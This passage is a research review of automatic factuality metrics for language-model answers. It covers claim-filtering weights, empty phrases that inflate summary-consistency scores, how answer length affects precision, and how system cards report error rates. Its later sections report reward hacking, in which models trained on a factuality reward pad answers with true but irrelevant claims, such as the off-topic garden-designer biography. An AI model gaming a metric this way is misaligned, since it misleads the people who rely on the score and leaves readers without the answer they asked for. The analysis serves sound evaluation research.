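The weights depend on a list of generic statements. For biographies there are nine, including that the person exists, breathes, has some abilities and is famous. A small model estimates the probability of a claim $c$ given each generic statement $h$, and the weight is

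$$w(c) = \min_h \bigl(-\log P(c \mid h)\bigr).$$

A claim that is almost certain given any one of the statements has a weight near zero. If its probability is at most 1 in 1,000, its weight is at least 6.9. The program would still include claims with tiny positive weights, so Jiang and colleagues subtract a small constant from every weight. This makes the weights of obvious claims negative, and the program leaves those claims out.

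The list is debatable because it includes "is famous" and "is a star", which are not true of most people. If a biography falsely called a little-known local politician famous, that claim would probably go unchecked.

To write the selection as a formula, let $x_i$ be 1 if the program keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f_i$ be 1 if the claim follows from its source sentence and 0 otherwise. The program solves

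$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i$$

under these conditions:

$$x_i \in \{0, 1\},$$

$$x_i + x_j \le 1 \quad \text{if claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse},$$

$$\sum_i f_i x_i \ge p \sum_i x_i.$$

The last condition requires at least a share $p$ of the kept claims to follow from their source sentences. The problem is an integer program, meaning that its unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it.

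### The astronaut and the finest split

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which a splitter turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four nested claims. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Claim about Collins | Assumed probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
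| Command Module Pilot | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| A pilot | 0.05 | 3.0 |

Each claim implies all those below it, so the program can keep only one. If every claim had a weight of 1, the total would be 1 whichever claim it kept, so the program might well keep "Collins was a pilot". With weights based on surprise, it keeps the first claim, which contains everything in the others. This result doesn't depend on the invented numbers, provided the model's estimates are consistent, because a more specific claim can never be more probable than a claim it implies.

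The choice of weights matters when the text contains an error. Suppose the biography wrongly gives the year as 1968. Without the filter, three of the four claims are supported and the sentence scores 75%. With surprise weights, the program keeps only the claim with the wrong year, so the score is zero. The filter removes some of the partial credit that splitting provides. With equal weights, the score would be 0% or 100%, depending on which claim the program kept.

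Equal weights also have a drawback when a claim splits into separate parts. Another example describes someone as highly motivated, with excellent communication and interpersonal skills. The splitter produces one claim about motivation, one about both skills together, and one about each skill alone. The program can keep the combined claim or the two single ones, but not all three. Counting the claim about motivation, the total is 2 with the combined claim and 3 with the single ones. Because the total is the number of claims kept, equal weights always favour the finest splitting.

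Surprise weights change this only in some cases. The program prefers a combined claim to its two parts $a$ and $b$ when

$$P(a \text{ and } b) < P(a) \times P(b),$$

since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. This holds when the two parts are unlikely to be true together. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text that says a coin landed both heads and tails. The combined claim is impossible, so the program keeps it, and the text scores zero instead of the 50% it would get for the two separate claims. This is useful against a model that lists alternatives in the hope that one is right.

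Skills usually go together, however. If 30% of people have excellent communication skills, 30% have excellent interpersonal skills and 20% have both, the combined claim has a weight of 1.6 and the single claims have a total of 2.4. The program would still choose the finer split. (The small constant it subtracts from each weight only tips near-ties towards the combined claim.)

The study illustrates a similar result with a text saying that Rami is a professional football player, plays centre-forward and belongs to a squad. The splitter extracts nine claims, several of them duplicates, and all are supported except the one about his position. The filter keeps four: that he is a professional, is a football player, is a centre-forward and belongs to a football squad. The score falls from 8 out of 9 to 3 out of 4. That is closer to what a reader would conclude, but two of the kept claims still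 overlap, because a centre-forward is by definition a football player. A person might count only two facts worth checking, the profession and the position, and score the text at 50%.

### Scores after filtering

These are Mistral's scores for the same texts with the filter in place.

| Subject and scoring method | Normal | Obvious | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
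| Biographies, SAFE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% |
| Places, FActScore | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Places, VeriScore | 76.9% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Medical questions, SAFE | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

The filter ranked texts as its makers intended, and normal text now has the highest score in every row. In the test with inserted errors, the original biographies had a filtered score of 49.6%. The biographies with errors scored 41.0%, and their score never rose above 43.1% however many padded sentences followed.

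The low scores for repetitive text are hard to explain, because a biography that repeats one true fact 20 times should be left with a single supported claim after filtering and score 100%. One explanation is that the filter keeps the most surprising wording, which is the most likely to have added something false. Even the hand-written examples change the fact as they reword it. The one about the actress Kalki Koechlin starts with Indian citizenship and moves on to Indian descent. The lists of alternatives for uncertain facts would also lower the score.

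Another explanation is that texts with no claims left after filtering count as zero. The score for GPT-2's obvious biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%, which would be very hard to explain otherwise. If so, a filtered score combines a text's accuracy with whether it has any claims left. That is reasonable for catching padding, but a filtered score of 36% doesn't mean that 64% of the text's informative claims were wrong.

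### What the medical answers lost

On most subjects, the filter lowered scores for normal text by less than 5 percentage points. Scores for normal medical answers fell by 12 points, from 83.4% to 71.3%. The questions came from ExpertQA, a set written by experts in their own fields.

Out of 100 claims at the original score, about 83 would be supported and 17 unsupported. Even if the filter removed only supported claims, it would have to discard 42 of them before the unsupported ones made up 29% of the remainder. Alternatively, it could have removed every claim from about one answer in seven and left the others unchanged. It may have done some of both, but either way it removed much more than a few repetitions.

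Whether the filter removed padding or useful facts depends on which claims it discarded. In an answer about ibuprofen, "Ibuprofen is a medicine" is padding for nearly any reader, and losing it does no harm. The filter might also classify "Ask a doctor first if you have kidney disease" as unsurprising if its generic statements for medicine include one about following medical advice, but some readers need that warning. And if the answer correctly says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, then wrongly says that it does so in half of all users, the filter keeps only the wrong claim, even though the reader learned something true and useful from the first.

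We can't tell from the scores how often each of these happened, but reading a sample of the discarded claims would show it. Some useful facts were probably lost, because the weights measure surprise and a patient's most important information is often unsurprising. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) instead weights claims by their importance to the question, so an unsurprising fact can count heavily if it is what the person asked for.

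The filter has the opposite problem with filler that isn't obvious, which can get a high weight. For example, the name of the director of *The Devil's Advocate* reveals little about the actor Lanny Flaherty, but the claim would get a high weight because nobody could guess it from the fact that Flaherty exists. An optional setting gives a claim zero weight if a model judges its source sentence irrelevant, but this brings back the difficulties with relevance checks. CORE also doesn't measure coverage.

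### The filter on ordinary biographies

Deliberate padding shows how far a score can rise, but not how far padding inflates the scores of ordinary text. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) applied the filter to the biographies by 12 models from the original FActScore study, using the most fine-grained of the splitting methods from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. Wanner and Van Durme also worked on CORE.

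The filter removed almost half of the claims as obvious or overlapping, reducing the average per biography from 43.5 to 24.0. The FActScore fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, because the removed claims were supported about as often as the rest. Padding in ordinary text therefore does not necessarily raise precision much.

Recall at $K$ would change much more. Multiplying the averages gives about 14 supported claims per biography before filtering and 8 after. With $K$ at 26, the value VeriScore uses for biographies, F1@K would fall from about 0.41 to 0.31.

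Rewriting sentences to stand alone before splitting them made the repetition worse. If every sentence about Quentin Tarantino first identifies him as an American filmmaker, the splitter extracts that fact each time. With this method, the filter lowered the score from 44.6% to 40.9%. The filter also missed some duplicates, such as several claims in a biography of Dr. Dre that all amounted to "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

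Such misses come from the models that judge whether one claim implies another. Jiang and colleagues tried three of these models, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so the choice among them is unimportant. But all three learned from largely the same training data and could share the same errors. Mistral-7B also split the text into claims and verified them in the main tests, so it judged its own biographies. However, its scores correlated at 0.95 with GPT-3.5's on the original FActScore data.

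Some ordinary answers do contain many claims for the filter to remove. Mistral wrote an encyclopedia-style text about North Sentinel Island that FActScore's splitter broke into 80 claims. Four of them say that the Sentinelese are a people or group of people, and others are fragments such as "Despite the risks." Jiang and colleagues report that the filter changed this text's precision by more than 80%.

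The main tests had no human judgments to check the scores against. They relied on the assumption that an obvious or repetitive text should never score higher than a normal one. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but meeting it doesn't show whether 49.6% is a more accurate score for Mistral's normal biographies than 54.0%.

One annotator also rated 40 ordinary texts by Mistral for repetitiveness and triviality. The filter had removed many claims from half of these texts and few from the other half.

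| Average rating | Few claims removed | Many claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitiveness | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| Triviality | 1.50 | 1.70 |

Jiang and colleagues say the removal rate correlates well with the ratings. With 20 texts in each group, however, the difference in repetitiveness amounts to a single text rated one point higher, and the difference in triviality to four points in total. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to confirm that the filter removes what a person would call padding.

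Both trained models are also small and old. A current model has learned more true facts that it could repeat, so it could presumably pad more effectively if trained to. A later section covers Amatya and colleagues' evidence that models trained to raise a factuality score pad even without examples of padding.

### Phrases without any content

Some automatic scores give a single number for how well a source supports a summary, without listing individual claims. The padding in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) had even less content than Mistral's, with no facts about the subject.

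Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and used them to build the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document. They scored each one alone, in place of a summary, and then appended it to real summaries.

Four of the six scores they tested, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, were easy to inflate. All four use models trained for related tasks. The phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting its factual errors by hand. The increase was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by GPT-4 or Gemini and those by much smaller models.

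Four published examples suggest how this happens. Ramprasad and Wallace chose them because the effect was strong, so they don't show its typical size.

| Score | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Average of the two | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

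For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the two parts' scores. The phrase dilutes any errors in the rest of the text, as one more supported claim would in a FActScore. With MiniCheck, for example, the score of a sentence claiming that water has a "structural memory" rose from almost zero to 0.49 when an unfinished sentence followed it. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined score is higher than the average, so the phrase seems to do more than dilute.

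Adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source had a similar effect. When Ramprasad and Wallace did this to summaries with known errors, most scores rose at least as much as they did when people corrected the errors. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated this with human-written summaries of court judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. They used six scores on each of the three datasets. The average rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons and stayed the same in one. It fell only when MiniCheck scored the legal summaries.

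Most of the increases were between 0.03 and 0.10. For the summaries of computer science papers, which averaged 43 sentences, AlignScore's average rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding one sentence with a perfect score to a text of that length would raise it to only about 0.23. GPT-4o inserted the sentences and may sometimes have made other changes, which could explain the gap. Large differences in length between summaries could also explain it.

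Ramprasad and Wallace found a general-purpose model much harder to mislead. When they asked GPT-4o mini to rate how well a summary agreed with its source, the empty phrases barely changed its ratings, and it consistently rated corrected summaries higher than faulty ones. But it didn't rely only on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace also gave it altered encyclopedia articles, each with one summary that matched the altered text and another that contradicted it but was true in reality. GPT-4o mini rated the summary that contradicted the article higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. This is rare, but it could matter for summaries of fiction or of documents that contain false statements.

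## Longer answers and their errors: why length often lowers the score

Safe, empty sentences raise factual precision, as the deliberately padded biographies showed. But most long answers also contain new facts, and those can be wrong. The verbose answers in Zhang and colleagues' study were less accurate, but uncertainty could have caused both the length and the errors. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the length themselves.

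They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts differed only in the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

To check the claims, they built a method called BAFE. A verifier first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, a model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, and the verifier checks it against the results of one Google search. A claim that fails both times counts as an error. Three people with free use of the internet checked 786 claims from biographies. BAFE matched their majority verdict on 89.3% of the claims, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore.

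Precision for biographies was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These averages understate how much less reliable the added text is, because they include the early claims, which are more likely to be correct. Suppose the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and a longer biography is a shorter one with text added. The second hundred words would then have a precision of about 90%, and the next three hundred about 89%. A 500-word biography would contain almost nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, but slightly under five times as many true claims.

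F1@K can rise even as precision falls. VeriScore sets $K$ to 26 for biographies. At that value, if a 100-word answer contains 12 claims and a 500-word answer contains 60, F1@K rises from 0.60 for the shorter answer to 0.95 for the longer one. The finding that length lowers the score therefore applies to precision, the only score Zhao and colleagues reported.

BAFE disagreed with people on about one claim in nine, a larger share than the whole drop in precision. Some of that drop could come from BAFE's own mistakes if its error rate rises with length. It may rise because the extra claims in a long biography are probably more obscure, and a single search may miss the evidence for them more often.

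### Three possible explanations

One possibility is that errors spread. A model bases each sentence on the text it has already written, so one false statement could lead to others. Zhao and colleagues tested this by marking each claim in a biography as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then computed the autocorrelation, which measures whether an error at one position goes together with an error $k$ positions later:

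$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{n-k}\, d_n}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the mark for claim $t$ minus the average mark, and $n$ is the number of claims. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Even the weak link between neighbours doesn't prove that errors spread, because a splitter can turn one false statement into two consecutive false claims.

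They also inserted errors into the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue from there.

| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| With inserted errors | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The inserted errors had almost no effect on the rest of the text. However, the published example only moves Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day. Little else in a biography depends on the exact date, and giving Ford the wrong profession might have affected the rest of the text more.

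Another possibility is that models become less accurate as the text before a sentence gets longer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two parts and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. The first part covered early life or personal life and varied in length. When the early-life part grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the personal-life part grew from about 150 to 450 words, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. Longer preceding text made no real difference, at least up to a few hundred words.

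The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion". A short biography can include only the best-known facts, while a long one has to include details the model recalls less reliably.

The researchers tested this by comparing two ways of asking for 400 words. In the single-topic version, one prompt asked for 400 words on a person's early life and another for 400 words on their career. In the two-topic version, both prompts asked for 200 words on each topic, in opposite orders. They pooled the claims from each version, so both topics contributed the same number of words. Precision was 86.0% for the single-topic version and 88.3% for the two-topic version. When personal life replaced career, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Across all the pairs of topics, the two-topic version scored 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points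 higher.

Facts exhaustion fits these results best because every answer in the comparison had the same requested length. Early errors had the same opportunity to lead to later ones in both versions, and the amount of preceding text was similar. The versions differed mainly in how many facts the model needed about a single topic.

The evidence is still indirect, since Zhao and colleagues could not inspect what GPT-4o had stored. One of their examples fits the explanation poorly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates an appointment as chief justice to 2009. The 100-word version dates it to February 2010, so the model could produce a better date but did not do so in the longer text.

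If a model runs short of reliable facts as it writes, each further hundred words should also be less accurate than the last. But by the rough calculation above, precision in the added text hardly changed after the second hundred words. Filler may be part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues noticed more filler, as well as more speculation, in the longer answers. BAFE doesn't check relevance, so it would have counted true filler as supported, hiding some of the decline.

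The results may not carry over to answers whose length the model chooses. A model may write more about famous people, whom its training data covers well, so longer answers could be more accurate on average. This might help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Zhao and colleagues cite two that found more errors in later text and one that found no increase in hallucinations in longer descriptions. They also tested only one model, and the results may differ for a model that can search the web, because it has many more facts to draw on.

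### New facts and repeated facts

These results are compatible with the padded biographies, because the effect of length on precision depends on what the extra text contains. Claims about details the model recalls poorly are usually true less often than the claims already in the answer, so adding them lowers precision. Adding restatements and obvious facts usually raises it.

Suppose an answer makes 20 different claims, 19 of them true, and we add 20 more claims. The table assumes that 90% of new facts are true and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

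| Added claims | Precision | False claims | Distinct true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 1 | 19 |
| 20 new facts | 92.5% | 3 | 37 |
| 20 restatements of true claims | 97.5% | 1 | 19 |
| 10 new facts and 10 restatements | 95.0% | 2 | 28 |

The answer with 20 new facts has the lowest precision, though it gives the reader almost twice as many true facts as the original. Whether the extra facts are worth two more errors depends on what the reader needs. The last answer has the same precision as the original but twice as many false claims. A model's precision can stay constant as its answers get longer even if its new facts are less reliable than its old ones, because repeating true claims raises precision.

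### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low error rate per claim can also coexist with a high chance that an answer contains a mistake. If a share $e$ of claims is false and errors are independent of each other, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims has at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With 2% of claims false, the chance grows quickly.

| Claims in the answer | Average number of false claims | Chance of at least one |
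|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 87% |

All four answers have an expected precision of 98%. Someone who follows every step of a 50-claim answer about medication is much more likely to act on an error than someone who follows a 10-claim answer. In practice, errors tend to cluster in answers on difficult subjects, so fewer answers would contain an error than the formula predicts.

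Padding widens the gap between the error rate per claim and the share of answers that contain an error. If a model adds 40 restatements of true claims to each 10-claim answer, the error rate per claim falls from 2% to 0.4%, but 18% of the answers still contain an error.

The rate per answer is also flawed, because a model can lower it by writing less. It also counts an answer with one wrong date the same as an answer with ten dangerous mistakes, unless the evaluators grade errors by severity.

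### What system cards report

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both rates for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked the answers for errors. The rate per claim includes minor and major errors, while the rate per response covers only major ones. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the number of correct claims, and the last column below is calculated from its figures.

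| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer errors than their predecessors, but also fewer correct claims. The thinking model's drop in correct claims was small compared with its improvement in accuracy, while the main model made about 13% fewer correct claims. Readers can see this tradeoff only because the chart includes the number of correct claims, though that number doesn't show whether the missing claims were useful or padding. The grader is also imperfect. It agreed with people on 75% of claims, and OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader tended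 to find more real errors than people did.

Anthropic reports the opposite change in its model Mythos 5.1. When answering factual questions without looking anything up, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, again describes both rates. The news site AIgazine gives the figures as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's rate per claim is much lower than in the August chart, but its rate per response is higher. The test or the model version must have changed, so figures from different cards are not comparable.

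OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows the clearest gap between the error rate per claim and the error rate per response. In tests on conversations where users had reported factual errors by earlier models, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains the difference by the larger number of claims in each response.

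The two percentages don't show how much more accurate the model became. If the 23% refers to a drop in the error rate per claim, responses with about 3% fewer false claims and 26% more claims in total would produce it, since 0.97 divided by 1.26 is 0.77. A model could reach these figures by adding many new facts and getting more of them right, or by giving nearly the same answers with about a quarter more claims that are restatements or obvious facts. Counting distinct, relevant claims would separate the two cases.

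For the next two models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead describe how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the specific error that a user reported. Neither measure improves when a model pads its answers with true statements. But the first improves when a model writes less, so readers need to know how long the answers were.

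The same cards give average answer lengths for a different test, HealthBench, which awards points when answers to health questions meet set criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, averaged 1,764 characters, and GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313. If Sol's answers were also about a quarter shorter in the factuality test, that alone could explain why it made "slightly fewer" errors. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1,760 characters, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so shorter answers are a less likely explanation for its larger improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized the Astra card for not always properly explaining how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

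On HealthBench, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. It estimated this adjustment by running several models at different levels of verbosity. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, scored highest of five models before the adjustment (64.2) and lowest after it (50.9). The deduction depends only on length, so a long answer loses the same number of points whether the extra text is padding or advice the patient needs.

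## Training on a factuality score: true but irrelevant claims

Jiang and colleagues taught their models to pad by training them on padded texts. A model could also learn to pad without such examples if developers use a factuality score as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and the model is adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn any habit that raises its factuality score, including habits that don't help the reader. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward goes up but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

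### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by a team at Meta and the University of Washington, describes a reward designed to guard against this danger. The team wanted to improve reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On six sets of questions, two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had factual precision 10 and 13 points lower than comparable models that answer without a long chain of thought.

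The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which first learned to imitate its own most precise answers to 3,000 questions, then went through reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward for an answer is

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu R.$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term grows with the number of supported claims. $R$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ weights detail and $\mu$ weights relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

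Each term in the reward is meant to block a shortcut. A model trained for precision alone can write one safe fact and stop, so the team added a reward for detail. But a model could then recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. In an early experiment, the model did something similar. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to reduce the reward for such answers.

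VeriScore counts the claims. The original program took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so the team ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

The next table shows results for different versions of the reward, averaged over the six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

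| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

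The team's main model was trained on precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. Compared with the untrained model, its precision was 23.1 points higher and it made 23% more supported claims.

The model trained for precision and detail scored highest on VeriScore, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. When the team looked more closely, they found that general, correct statements that had little to do with the question had inflated the model's figures for both precision and detail.

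### What the precision term pays for

The detail term explicitly rewards a higher claim count, and the precision term also rewards it. The precision term equals $P \times T/(T+1)$, where $P$ is precision and $T$ is the total number of claims, so it increases with $T$ when $P$ stays the same. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 8/11, or 0.73, on this term, while one with 32 out of 40 gets 32/41, or 0.78.

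This effect is small for long answers and large for short ones. An answer with a single correct claim scores 0.50, so a model that answers a simple question in one true sentence scores lower than one that writes ten claims and gets two of them wrong. Adding three true filler claims to the one-sentence answer raises its score to 0.80.

Filler also raises the reward for long answers, because it raises precision. As with precision, adding claims increases the reward's first term when the supported share of those claims exceeds the term's current value. That value is always slightly below precision, so adding claims as accurate as the rest of the answer raises the reward, and adding obvious truths raises it more.

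The relevance term can only partly offset this. Its weight in the main model was 0.1, so losing it lowers the total by at most 0.1. Adding seven true filler claims to the answer with 8 true claims out of 10 raises the first term from 0.73 to 0.83, a gain of slightly more than 0.1 before rounding.

### The garden designer

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, their trained model wrote that it was not sure it had any information about him. It then explained what garden designers do, named three famous ones, and apologized for having no information about Suarez.

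The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. A factuality score of 0.93 requires at least 13 supported claims, but the model could reach that number in few sentences because the splitter divided them into small claims. For example, it drew four claims from a sentence saying that garden designers consider climate, soil and the desired look when they plan gardens, one for the planning and one for each consideration.

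If the answer had ended after the statement that the model had no information about the subject, it would have contained no claims, and its factuality term would have been zero. A real attempt at a biography would probably have scored above zero but below 0.93, since only about a third of the claims in this model's biographies were supported. So when the model has no information about a subject, its answer scores highest if it makes true claims about something else.

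Amatya and colleagues list similar cases. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple, and its answer scored 0.84. For Alexandre Hohagen, the model explained where the two names come from and scored 0.75. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

The zero for relevance is weaker evidence than it looks. An answer gets zero whenever the judge doesn't prefer it to the untrained model's answer, as happened in about two thirds of cases, including many answers that were presumably on topic. The examples also come from a first training run in which Amatya and colleagues mistakenly left out the relevance term. They scored relevance afterwards, so the score couldn't have discouraged irrelevant answers during training. The answers are still plainly off topic to anyone who reads them.

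They are also more honest than an invented biography. The reader learns nothing about Suarez, but isn't misled about him either.

### Five methods on the same model

The other four methods use different rewards.

| Method | What training favours |
|---|---|
| FLAME | The answer with higher factual precision, for questions that ask for facts |
| FactAlign | Answers whose F1@100 is above the model's own average, and sentences that are factual |
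| KnowRL | Correct short answers (+2) and refusals (+1) over wrong answers (−1) |
| FAITH | Short answers that match a known answer, adjusted for whether the model seems to know it |

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting and did not fully reproduce any paper's results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the long answers with VeriScore, once as usual and once after a language model filtered out irrelevant claims. The general questions come from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. The table omits FAITH because its answers shrank to about one word.

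| Model | Biographies: claims | Precision | Precision after filter | General questions: claims | Precision | Precision after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 29.4 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 26.6 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 28.1 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 33.1 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 25.4 | 62.4% | 47.1% |

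Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. FactGRPO's model included at least one filler claim in 36% of the biographies it wrote.

The filter doesn't remove restatements, because a repeated claim is as relevant as the original. It would keep both of the two near-identical claims from the model trained with FactAlign that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader. VeriScore also gave credit for fragments. Its splitter extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, and the verifier marked them as supported.

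The drops are less certain than they look, because in the human audit the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed. If that share applied to all the claims behind the drops, the true figures would be closer to 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general questions. This adjustment is rough because about half the claims in the audit sample were unsupported, whereas filler consists only of supported claims. The annotators were also told to choose "irrelevant" when in doubt, so even 55% may overstate the filter's accuracy. The filter's errors probably inflate the 36% figure too, since one wrongly removed claim is enough to put a biography in that group.

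### Whether training taught the model to add filler

Amatya and colleagues describe the FactGRPO results as reward hacking. They show that the average reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, as the formula implies. This establishes that the model is rewarded for filler, but most of the evidence from their experiment suggests that the training didn't cause the model to write it.

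They trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights, whereas the Meta team had trained the whole model. The average reward barely changed, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. If the model had learned a trick that increased its reward, the average should have risen more by the end.

The number of claims didn't rise either. The untrained model's biographies had 27.6 claims on average. FactGRPO's had 25.5 after the imitation stage and 25.4 after reinforcement learning. Answers to general questions went from 29.4 claims to 25.5 after imitation and 25.4 after reinforcement learning. The reward therefore had almost no effect on the number of claims the model made.

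Filler was also common without this reward. FactGRPO had filler in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share of the four methods in the table, and the other three had it in up to 46%. KnowRL's reward is designed for short questions and has no term that favors extra claims in a biography. The filter lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model, more than for any trained model, and least for FactGRPO. Even before training, Llama-3.1 probably tended to change the subject when it lacked information about a person.

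General questions are the exception, where FactGRPO lost 15.3 points and the untrained model lost 12.7. The filter removed a quarter of FactGRPO's supported claims and a fifth of the untrained model's. Training may have added some filler, but Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, and the difference is small compared with the filter's error rate.

They also repeated the FactGRPO training with the relevance term. If the model had been learning to write filler, this run should have produced less of it. Filtering lowered precision by 4.4 points on biographies and about 16 on general questions without the term, and by 4.1 and about 15 with it. The term made no measurable difference at this length of training.

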